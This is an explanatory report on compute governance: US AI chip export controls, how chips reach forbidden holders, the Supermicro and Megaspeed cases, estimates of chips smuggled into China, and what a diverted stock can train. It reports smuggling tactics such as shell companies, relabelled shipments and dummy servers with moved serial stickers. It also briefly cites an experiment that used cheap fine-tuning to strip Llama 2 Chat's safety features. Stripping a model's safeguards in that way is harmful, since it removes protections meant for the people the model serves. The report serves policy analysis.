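# Robustness of compute governance when AI chips go to the wrong actors

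## What compute governance is and how allocation can fail

Compute governance means using control over AI chips and data centres to monitor, steer or restrict how AI is developed and used. Compute is short for computing power, and an AI chip is a data-centre processor built for AI work, such as Nvidia's H100. Governments already do a version of this. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computation.

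Much of compute governance consists of deciding who may have chips. An allocation failure occurs when chips, or the use of them, go to an actor the regulator meant to exclude. A buyer may resell chips, a thief may steal them from a warehouse, a data centre may rent its machines to a shell company, or a regulator may grant a licence it later regrets. The robustness of compute governance depends on how much control remains after such a failure.

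### Chips and how to count them

AI chips are used for training and inference. In training, a developer runs a model over a large body of data and adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well. In inference, someone runs the finished model to get answers or carry out tasks. A frontier training run uses thousands of chips at once, often tens of thousands, while running a single copy of a finished model takes only a few.

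Computational work is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetical steps such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP measures the total amount of computation, not its speed. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP for a whole training run. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold soon becomes outdated.

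US export rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. To add up a mixed stock of hardware, researchers convert it into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same total capacity.

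On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued new limits on renting out chips abroad. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. That is about 750 H100s, by a conversion that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats from TechCrunch. A thousand H100s provide 15.8 million TPP, which would exceed the threshold.

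### Why governments aim at chips

AI developers need data, algorithms and compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is the easiest of these to govern. Three of its four reasons are that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. It is detectable because a large AI data centre can cover several football fields, draw over 100 megawatts and need multiple permits. It is excludable because whoever has a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can easily copy a published algorithm. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and check their specifications.

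The last reason is that very few firms make them. In the figures Sastry and colleagues collected, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs (graphics processors, the main type of AI chip). Taiwan's TSMC did about 90% of the most advanced contract chipmaking in 2020, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

These properties do not hold up equally well once chips reach the wrong actors. Sastry and colleagues note that whoever has a chip decides who may use it, if only by unplugging it, so a smuggler's customer gains the power to exclude others that the regulator was counting on. Detectability depends on scale. A few dozen chips in an ordinary server room attract no attention, and even a large site might be underground or inside another industrial plant.

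Quantifiability helps more. Nobody can copy a chip the way they can copy a stolen model, so a loss of 1,000 chips is still a loss of 1,000 chips a year later. Concentration of supply also helps a little, because the wrong holder must go back to the same few suppliers for spares and replacements. An Nvidia spokesman quoted in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* (Maruccia, 2025) said the company provides no support or repairs for restricted products.

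### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues divide what a government can do with this leverage into three capacities. Visibility is knowing who has chips and how they use them, for instance through a registry of chip transfers or reports from cloud providers (firms that rent out computing power over the internet). Allocation is influencing who gets compute, for instance by denying chips through export controls or providing compute through public supercomputers. Enforcement is preventing or responding to rule violations, with measures ranging from limits built into the chip to prosecution. The three overlap, as when a government enforces a rule by withholding chips from a firm that broke it.

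Sastry and colleagues call allocation "a blunt tool". It requires the regulator to know in advance which actors will do harm, but most users of compute have a mixture of purposes, and determined users get around restrictions. This is part of their case for enforcement in hardware. They say in a footnote that such mechanisms are more robust to failures of allocation, because a limit built into a chip stays with it when it changes hands. They also stress that the mechanisms are speculative and that nobody has shown them to be feasible.

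A chip in the wrong hands may still be controllable if someone has built the other two layers. A cloud provider that discovers a bad customer can close the account the same day. Export controls alone leave much less to fall back on. Ansari observes that they presuppose some way to check a chip's end use after sale and to detect diversion through third countries, but provide neither. That leaves ordinary police work. According to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*, the US Justice Department has brought roughly six smuggling cases. Convicting smugglers does not disable the chips they have already delivered.

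### How chips reach the wrong holder

The best documented route is diversion, in which a permitted buyer passes chips on to a forbidden one. GZERO Media reports that in one US case, prosecutors allege that smugglers routed servers to China through Taiwan and Southeast Asia and set up dummy servers to show inspectors. The research group Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips supply around a third of China's AI compute, and possibly most of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

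Unlike diversion, theft gives the owner every reason to report it. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, expects theft where economic pressure puts powerful chips in places with little oversight. A hacker may also steal computing time without moving the chips. This is the mildest case, since the owner can cut off the hacker's access once they notice.

When a buyer uses a front company, the paperwork is false from the start. In a case Maruccia describes, prosecutors allege that a firm called Janford Realtor was the intermediary for Nvidia chips bound for China.

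Allocation can also fail without the chips moving. A data centre may rent them, knowingly or not, to a customer who is acting for someone else. The November 2026 rule addresses this by looking through the direct customer to the company that ultimately benefits, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The permitted owner may also turn malicious. Checks on identity or location won't detect this, because the owner, address and licence are all in order and only the work on the chips has changed.

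Finally, a government can come to regret a lawful sale because its policy has changed or the regulator has learned something new. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the review of certain chip exports to China from a presumption of denial to a case-by-case decision. If a later administration reversed this change, some of the chips would already have been delivered. Under the November rule, chips already installed in a foreign data centre can need a new authorisation if their use changes, according to the National Law Review, but this only works if the owner cares about American law.

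Real cases mix these types. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, joined Nvidia's cloud partner programme in 2023. It allegedly acquired servers that ended up with a technology company in Shanghai, and by December 2026 it was on a US trade blacklist. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, has maintained that he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips. If the allegations are right, the case began as an approved sale, then became a diversion and later a regret.

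### Who the wrong holder might be

A state that wants frontier models needs many chips running for years. It can shelter them from foreign courts, hide the building that houses them and pay engineers to take a chip apart. A company wants much the same hardware but is easier to pressure because it has bank accounts, suppliers and executives who travel.

Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, worry that criminal and terrorist groups might train their own models or fine-tune models that someone else has released, which means adapting them with a little further training. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used fine-tuning to remove the safety features from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and a single GPU. No plausible rule about chips will stop fine-tuning on that scale. Regulators have more options against a group that needs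 a whole facility. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that automatic location checks would make it harder to divert chips to such a facility undetected.

How strong a protection must be also depends on who holds the chips. Ansari distinguishes commercial, non-state and nation-state adversaries and concludes that governance hardware should aim to be tamper-evident, meaning that attacks leave traces, rather than absolutely tamper-proof.

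### Robustness, and four questions to ask of any design

Robustness is how much of a regime's protection survives a given amount of allocation failure. A regime may still work after fifty chips go to the wrong actors but fail after fifty thousand do.

1. Is the misplacement noticed, and how soon?
2. Can control be recovered?
3. How does the loss grow with the number of chips?
4. What does it cost to defeat the protection once, and does that defeat it everywhere?

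Comparing a buyer's purchases with its data-centre capacity can reveal that chips are being diverted. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, citing Bloomberg, describes a Bangkok company called OBON that bought about $2.5 billion of AI servers, which allegedly went straight to China. US officials say Nvidia should have seen that OBON lacked the 100 megawatts of data-centre space needed to house them. Nvidia replies that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is not a red flag. Requiring chips to report their location would provide a signal that is harder to explain away. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), the authorities would be alerted if a large number of chips stopped reporting, though a single chip that did so would probably just be broken.

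Recovery can mean seizing the hardware, disabling it remotely or closing an account. Seizure works only within the enforcing country's borders. GZERO Media points out that vendors inside China break no local law by selling restricted chips, and public records show that Chinese universities and research institutes have bought them.

How the harm grows with the number of misallocated chips depends on who holds them. A group that wants to fine-tune a released model can do nearly all of its harm with the first few chips, and the next thousand add little. A state that wants to train a frontier model gains little from the first few chips but a great deal once it has enough for a serious training run.

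The literature disagrees about how much leakage is tolerable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says governments can be confident that no covert, dangerous development is under way if they can account for nearly all AI chips and verify that those chips are doing something else. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that it is probably enough to govern the frontier as it advances, because actors with more compute will stay ahead and can use their lead to build countermeasures. The disagreement turns on whether the danger lies in being ahead or in reaching some fixed level of capability. If a model of a certain strength can help to make a pathogen, the stronger models that others have offer little protection unless those others have actually built the defence.

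Each forged certificate gets only one shipment through, but someone who finds a flaw in a chip's design may be able to unlock every chip of the same kind, which security engineers call a class break. The cost of developing such an attack is spread over all the attacker's chips, so a $10 million attack comes to $10,000 a chip for 1,000 chips and $100 a chip for 100,000.

### A thousand missing chips

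Suppose someone ships 1,000 H100s from a permitted data centre to a forbidden holder. If each chip has four years of useful life left, the shipment diverts 48,000 chip-months.

Under a regime that only licenses sales, the licence was valid at the time of sale and nobody has a duty to check again. An informant or a customs officer may still discover the diversion, and the police can seize the chips if they are within reach. Otherwise the new holder gets all 48,000 chip-months. Diverting 2,000 chips would have doubled the loss. The smugglers had to get past very few safeguards, although they must do so again for each shipment.

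Suppose each chip also stops working unless the regulator renews its permission every month. If the data centre reports the loss at once and the regulator refuses to renew, the last permission runs out within a month and the holder gets at most 1,000 chip-months, about 2% of the total. If the loss is discovered only after three months, the holder gets between 3,000 and 4,000. But if the data centre's owner is complicit and keeps applying for renewals as though the chips were still in their racks, the holder may get the full total. Renewal makes recovery almost automatic once the regulator knows about a loss, so the outcome depends almost entirely on whether and how soon the loss is detected.

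It also makes the fourth question more important. Someone who finds a way to bypass the renewal check regains the full 48,000 chip-months, and the same method may work on every other chip of that design, including chips now with well-behaved owners. The regulator could then be worse off than under plain sale licences, if it had trusted the renewal check and so approved sales it would otherwise have refused.

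## Export licences and customer checks, and how chips get past them

Most compute governance in force today consists of point-of-sale controls, which restrict who may receive a chip but have little effect on what happens to it afterwards. The American export controls on AI chips are the main example. A shipment has to pass several checks between the factory and the customer, and criminal cases from the past few years show how people have allegedly got past them.

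### A controlled sale, step by step

The exporter begins by classifying the chip. Under rules from October 2023, a data-centre chip needs a licence for China if its TPP is 4,800 or more, and weaker chips need one too if their performance is high for their silicon area. The H100's TPP of about 15,800 far exceeds the 4,800 threshold. Smugglers have little reason to cheat at this stage, because manufacturers can legally design chips that stay below the thresholds. Nvidia did so with the H20, whose TPP of about 2,370 is just under one of the rule's lower limits, 2,400. The H20 is slow at arithmetic but moves data in and out of memory faster than an H100, which makes it good at inference. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China legally imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or about 220,000 H100e, between their introduction in 2024 and their restriction in April 2025.

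Whether a sale needs a licence also depends on where the chips are going. Exports to China and Hong Kong need one. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that a company in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand could generally buy the same servers without a licence until November 2026, when BIS extended the requirement to those three countries, Indonesia and Brazil. A smuggler could therefore avoid applying for a licence by finding a buyer in a neighbouring country, then illegally shipping the chips on to China.

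Sellers do most of the customer screening. They check the buyer's name, owners and address, and look for warning signs such as an enormous order from a new company. They also consult the Entity List, the Commerce Department's blacklist of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. This check catches only companies already on the list, and the department added no names between October 2025 and November 2026, when it listed Megaspeed, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). A smuggler can register a new company whenever an old one attracts attention. Most of the Chinese chip sellers whom journalists interviewed said they used shell companies overseas, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think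 tank.

The boxes then have to pass through customs, where officers mostly see a declared description and a sealed package. Officers in a transit country also have no particular duty to enforce American law. Some sellers in CNAS's sources had relabelled their shipments as tea or toys.

Finally, an official or the manufacturer may visit the customer to check that the equipment is where it should be. These end-use checks are the only step in which anyone looks at a chip after delivery. They are rare and show only what is in the building that day. Epoch AI mentions a broker calling himself William who arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company. The order was so large that Nvidia's staff had to inspect the installation, but Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips among the alleged diversions.

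### Supermicro and the dummy servers

In the largest prosecution so far, the accused allegedly got past the seller's screening, the shipping controls and the end-use checks. The case concerns Supermicro, a Californian firm that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who had co-founded the company and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who managed sales in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker.

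The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes an alleged scheme that relied on a Southeast Asian firm the indictment calls Company-1. At the defendants' direction, Company-1 ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Supermicro assembled many of them in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes for China. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

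Company-1 bought $2.5 billion worth of servers, of which prosecutors tie $510 million to particular weeks. They also allege in the indictment that "most of the servers" went to China, but give no total. Epoch AI therefore assumes that the diverted servers were worth between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion.

According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Supermicro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits as Company-1's orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases, so that Company-1 would seem to have enough data-centre space for the servers it was buying. Comparing a customer's purchases with its data-centre space is little use if the customer can forge the leases.

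The defendants allegedly also got past physical inspections by staging thousands of non-working replica servers in the places where Company-1 claimed to be storing the real ones. Supermicro's auditors visited one such warehouse in August 2025. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and move them onto the replicas. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing it.

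The inspections came too late to stop the $510 million batch, whose servers had left by mid-May, three months before the audit and about seven before the government's visit. An inspector who had spotted the first replica immediately could have helped to stop later shipments and build a case, but could not have recovered anything already in China.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the court has moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Sun's plea makes the existence of a scheme much harder to doubt, but it does not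 establish what Liaw knew or how many servers arrived.

Supermicro itself is not a defendant. In August 2026, its independent directors reported that they found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged smuggling, but the company dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its rules. Gerut points out that an internal review in 2024, when prosecutors say the scheme was already running, examined 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone at the company was evading the controls.

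### Megaspeed and the missing GPUs

The Megaspeed case rests on a gap between the number of GPUs the company reportedly imported and the number Nvidia counted at its sites. Bloomberg reported that the Singaporean cloud company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI, which quotes both figures, records the missing 50,000 as about 111,000 H100 equivalents, because most of them seem to be newer and faster than the H100.

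Such a gap is grounds for suspicion, but it doesn't show where the chips are. Some could have been in storage, in transit or at an uncatalogued site. Nvidia said in December 2025 that its review had found no evidence of diversion and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It has large Chinese customers, especially Alibaba, but renting them computing power abroad is different from shipping them chips and was generally legal at the time.

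The US government was slow to act on its suspicions about Megaspeed. It opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), citing a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, reports that Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list in June 2025. At about the same time, American investigators visited Megaspeed's premises with the Singaporean authorities and interviewed one of its executives, Alice Huang, according to a Reuters report carried in Denar.mk's *Нови проблеми Nvidia*. The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 23 November 2026. For 17 months, another supplier checking that list would not have found a customer that Nvidia had already stopped serving.

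Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, before the listing, after news broke of an affair with Alice Huang, whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing calls the accusation groundless, and Megaspeed says she left the company in August 2025. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang on the day of the listing, after President Trump assured the directors that his return posed no threat to national security, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. Nvidia says it has formed a committee to oversee export compliance. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has publicly asked whether Nvidia knew its client, and Democrats in Congress are looking into whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department's investigation.

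The relationship raises a fair question about how independently Nvidia could judge this customer, but it is not evidence of where the 50,000 GPUs are. The blacklisting doesn't settle their location either. As Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out, the Commerce Department cited a "significant risk" of diversion without stating that any had occurred. The American and Singaporean investigations were both still open in November 2026.

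Experts also disagree about how much the listing adds. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls in the Biden administration, noticed that it lacked Footnote 4, a designation that extends a company's ban to foreign-made goods containing American technology. Nearly all of Nvidia's AI chips are made in Taiwan, so he thinks the listing will have almost no effect on Megaspeed's supply. BIS replies that other rules already cover advanced AI chips wherever they are made. Tom's Hardware agrees with BIS, and adds that the listing matters because officials will now reject licence applications from Megaspeed by default. On either reading, the listing affects future sales, and the GPUs that Megaspeed has already imported will keep running wherever they are.

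### Smaller cases and a small enforcement budget

Other prosecutions follow the same pattern on a smaller scale. According to Epoch AI, a plea deal in the case against the company Hao Global is evidence that 1,776 H100s reached China. The US Department of Justice has charged Zheng, Kelly and English, a Chinese national and two US citizens, with conspiring from May 2023 to obtain servers in the names of Thai companies and send them to China. In early 2025, Singapore's authorities arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million.

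BIS has few resources for finding more. CNAS put the agency's entire budget at $191 million in 2025, of which about $55 million went on enforcing export controls. That enforcement budget had fallen in real terms even as Congress and the White House gave the agency more to do. CNAS estimated that smugglers had made about $140 million in profit from three cases reported in the press, more than twice what BIS spent in a year on enforcing all export controls. The White House requested $313 million for the agency for 2026, and CNAS argued that the increase would probably pay for itself, because several of the smuggling cases from 2024 could each have brought in over $200 million in penalties. This seems optimistic, because penalties are harder to collect from a shell company in Kuala Lumpur, which may have no assets left by the time anyone sues it, than from a listed American manufacturer.

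CNAS's proposal to pay whistleblowers looks more promising. Staging thousands of fake servers takes warehouse workers, drivers and clerks, and any of them could report it. CNAS models the proposal on the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which has led to between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties since 2011. CNAS would also require chip owners abroad to prove periodically that their chips are not in China, an idea that the proposed Chip Security Act takes up.

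### How many chips have got through

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so researchers have to infer the total from known cases. The most detailed estimate, which Epoch AI published in April 2026, calculates the total in two ways, one based on chips leaving the legal supply chain and the other on chips reaching buyers in China.

Epoch AI's diversion model starts from a database of smuggling allegations from 2024 and 2025, covering about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Allegations involving Supermicro and Megaspeed account for nearly nine-tenths of that computing capacity. Epoch AI lowers these figures because some allegations may be false or exaggerated and some chips may never have arrived. It also allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's chips went to China. It then raises the result to account for undetected smuggling.

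That last step matters most, and for it Epoch AI assumes that between 10% and 80% of smuggling has come to light, with a median of 25% (a note in the same report gives the upper end as 60%). There is no direct evidence for this rate, so the researchers drew on studies of other offences, in which about 25% of tax evasion and about a third of corporate fraud comes to light. They set the rate higher than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier transactions.

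Estimates of total smuggling depend heavily on the share that has been detected. Suppose known cases account for 150,000 H100e that reached China. The true total is then about 190,000 if 80% of smuggling has been detected, 600,000 if 25% has, and 1.5 million if 10% has. Epoch AI's full diversion model gives similar results, with a median of about 530,000 H100e and a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

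The resale model multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters have supplied rough figures for both. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoke to 25 of them, while the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell restricted chips and spoke to 11. Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 vendors for 2024 and between 20 and 200 for 2025, when there was less reporting. It assumes a typical vendor sells between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and raises the upper limit for the months in 2025 when the H20 was restricted. The Financial Times reported that one reseller, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million of chips in that period.

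Some buyers arrange their own imports and never deal with a vendor. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through the market that reporters can see, and adjusts for the rest. With this adjustment, the resale model gives a median estimate of about 700,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The main estimate, an average of the two models with more weight on diversion, is that 660,000 H100e were smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of all the AI compute in China and about 3% of the world's, comparable to what the American developer xAI had at the time. At the top of the range, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

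The two halves of the estimate agree fairly well, but this is weaker support than it seems because both have very wide intervals and some of the same chips probably appear in both. Supermicro's servers, for instance, appear in the indictment and were also popular with the resellers the Financial Times investigated.

Two earlier estimates were similar. CNAS covered 2024, and Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended its figure through 2025. The table gives the medians as Epoch AI reports them, with 90% intervals in brackets.

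| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | to the end of 2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | to the end of 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

The estimates are closer on the number of chips than on computing capacity, because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved newer models, with more H100s and H200s in 2024 than CNAS assumed and more B200s and B300s in 2025 than ChinaTalk assumed. The indictment supports this to some extent, since it alleges that the diverted chips included B200s. But the three estimates are hardly independent, since ChinaTalk started from CNAS's number and Epoch AI modelled its resale estimate on CNAS's method.

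CNAS researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. They estimated that the stock sellers claimed to have implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. They describe the data as patchy and probably unreliable, and sellers may well advertise chips they have yet to obtain. Still, so many open advertisements would be odd if hardly anyone could get the chips.

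The detection rate in these estimates is the share of smuggling that eventually comes to light, usually after the chips have arrived, so it does not measure how well enforcement works. If a quarter of 660,000 smuggled H100e has been discovered, investigators know of 165,000 H100e, most of which are still running in China.

### What a seller can still withhold

Once a chip has changed hands, the seller can still refuse to repair it, replace it, supply software updates or advise on its use. Point-of-sale control leaves no other leverage unless the police can seize the hardware. *The Super Micro AI accelerator smuggling scandal*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Nvidia responded to the Supermicro charges by calling unlawful diversion to China "a losing proposition across the board", because the company provides no service or support for such systems.

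Buyers pay well above the manufacturer's price for smuggled chips, so they evidently expect to get good use out of them even without a warranty. Epoch AI notes that the chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times that price. In one case, hardware that would have cost about $50 million was resold for more than $103 million.

Nvidia's argument has some merit. Chips fail, and a cluster of thousands needs a steady supply of parts and expert help, so a company without the manufacturer's support will get less work out of the same hardware. A buyer who pays twice the normal price also gets half as many chips for its money. In effect, the controls impose a heavy surcharge on forbidden buyers. This will deter some and limit how much others can buy, but a government that regards AI as a strategic priority can pay it. The surcharge may also have been small at times. In September 2024 the Financial Times reported,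 in a headline cited by CNAS, that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States.

Withholding software is an even weaker control. Nvidia offers much of the software for its chips as a free download, and an engineer in Shenzhen can get a copy from a colleague in Singapore. A chip also keeps working without updates, though its owner gradually falls behind because later versions may run faster or support new kinds of model.

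### Limiting the loss in each country

If regulators can't get chips back, they can still limit how many go to places where they might disappear. The Biden administration tried this with its AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025. The rule let the United States and 18 close allies buy chips more or less freely and continued to bar sales to China and other countries under American arms embargoes. Every other country received a quota of about 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s.

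If smugglers had obtained every chip in one country's quota, the loss would have stopped at 50,000 H100e. Epoch AI counts about 141,000 H100e in the alleged Supermicro diversion and about 111,000 in the Megaspeed gap. The quota would have limited the loss in Malaysia, for example, even if officials had misjudged every customer there.

The limit would have been looser in practice because the rule had exemptions. A buyer could order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these did not count against the quota. Thirty shell companies, each ordering the maximum, could have brought in another 51,000 chips every year. Companies that passed a government security review could also buy much larger amounts outside the quota. That made sense as long as the reviews were reliable, but it meant the limit again depended on judging customers correctly.

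The quotas also did less to limit the worldwide total. About 120 countries had one, and together they allowed some six million H100e, nine times Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling. A smuggler who had used up one country's quota could have moved to the next, although each move would have required new companies, warehouses and freight routes, and a sudden rush of orders to a country with few data centres would have looked suspicious. But enforcing the rule would have required an accurate count of all those orders, and BIS was already short of staff for its existing checks.

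The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. It called the rule bureaucratic and said it insulted dozens of friendly countries by giving them second-class status. Nvidia had also lobbied against it. Their objections reflect a real drawback of the design. A quota small enough to limit smuggling also restricts honest buyers, who are probably the majority in most countries. The rule was dropped before anyone could observe how this trade-off would work in practice.

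### When the government changes its mind

If a government later regrets a lawful sale, investigators will find no violation, because the licence was genuine and the paperwork was accurate.

American policy on chip exports to China has reversed more than once. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to be exportable. In July it said it would grant the licences after all, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. China then restricted imports of the H20. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% share. In January 2026, BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Among other conditions, an independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips, and sales of a model to China may not exceed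 half of its sales to American customers. Nvidia then petitioned the Chinese authorities to accept the chips, and by March Chinese companies had placed the first preliminary orders, according to Tom's Hardware.

The H200 is a bigger concession than the H20 was. Its TPP is the same as the H100's and almost seven times the H20's, and its memory is larger and faster than the H100's. Licences for 660,000 H200s would give China as much computing capacity as was smuggled in by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate.

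Nvidia and the administration have argued that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware and software, and that if Nvidia leaves the market, its customers will go to Huawei, whose chips will improve with the money and experience. Licensed sales also leave a record of who bought what, and they undercut smugglers. The Financial Times found that more than $1 billion worth of AI chips reached China illegally in the months when the H20 was under restriction, and Epoch AI notes that demand on the grey market seemed to fall when the government first lifted the restriction.

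Opponents reply that chips are what Chinese developers lack most, so supplying them gives away the main American advantage. According to CNAS, only two of the 22 notable models built entirely in China by 2025 for which the hardware is known were trained on Chinese chips. In a commentary for the same think tank, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argue that the United States gains little from selling the chips and should rent out computing power instead, because a provider can cut off a customer's access.

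The effect of refusing to sell chips to China depends largely on how quickly China can make good chips in quantity. If Huawei will soon be able to supply the whole market, Nvidia loses its customers and Chinese developers are delayed only briefly. If Chinese production remains limited, every H200 sold adds to what China would otherwise have. CNAS's figure on models supports the second view for the years up to 2025, but Chinese chipmakers have had time to improve since. The two sides also disagree about why the US lead matters. A year's delay matters much more to someone who expects a dangerous capability within that year than to someone who sees a commercial contest that will last for decades.

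A licensing decision can release more chips in a year than smugglers could, and this difference in scale is what matters most for the robustness of the regime. Smugglers have to work through brokers, warehouses and fake paperwork, and they risk prison with each shipment, whereas nobody takes that risk in a licensed sale. The conditions attached to a licence offer little protection once the chips are in China, because American officials need the Chinese government's consent to inspect a site there. Washington also has no legal claim on chips that a customer has bought.

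The proposed AI OVERWATCH Act would make such decisions harder. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it in December 2025, and his committee approved it 42 to 2 the following month. Much as with arms sales, the administration would have to notify Congress before licensing a sale of advanced chips to China or another adversary, and Congress would then have 30 days to block it by joint resolution. But the president can veto a joint resolution, and Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way. The delay and publicity might still discourage an administration from approving sales it would find hard to defend publicly. The bill would offer no way to recover chips that had already shipped.

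## What a diverted stock of chips can do

If nobody can recover a shipment of chips, the harm it does depends on how much computation the new holder gets out of it. For training, a short formula gives a first estimate:

Total computation = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the number of operations per second a chip can perform under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the share of that speed that chips reach in a real run. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another.

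An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about 396 trillion at 40% utilisation. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, that comes to 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP per chip. A 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP therefore needs about 32,500 H100s, and one at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP needs about 3,250.

Other reasonable assumptions give somewhat different answers. An H100 performs 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, and some developers now use 8-bit for much of their training. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) assumes 8-bit training at 30% utilisation when it estimates the output of a frontier data centre. With those assumptions, 10^26 FLOP takes only about 21,700 H100s.

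A holder with fewer chips can compensate by running them for longer, but the chips' lifespan limits this. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take eight years on 1,000 H100s. Epoch AI thinks Nvidia's data-centre chips typically last three to six years, so most of the stock would wear out before the run finished.

### Comparison with frontier training runs

The largest training run that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026 was Grok 4's, at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. xAI had released the model a year earlier. Matching that run in 90 days would take about 163,000 H100s. The table applies the formula to stocks of different sizes. The smallest is a typical order from one Chinese vendor, who told the New York Times that companies bought 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, according to Epoch AI.

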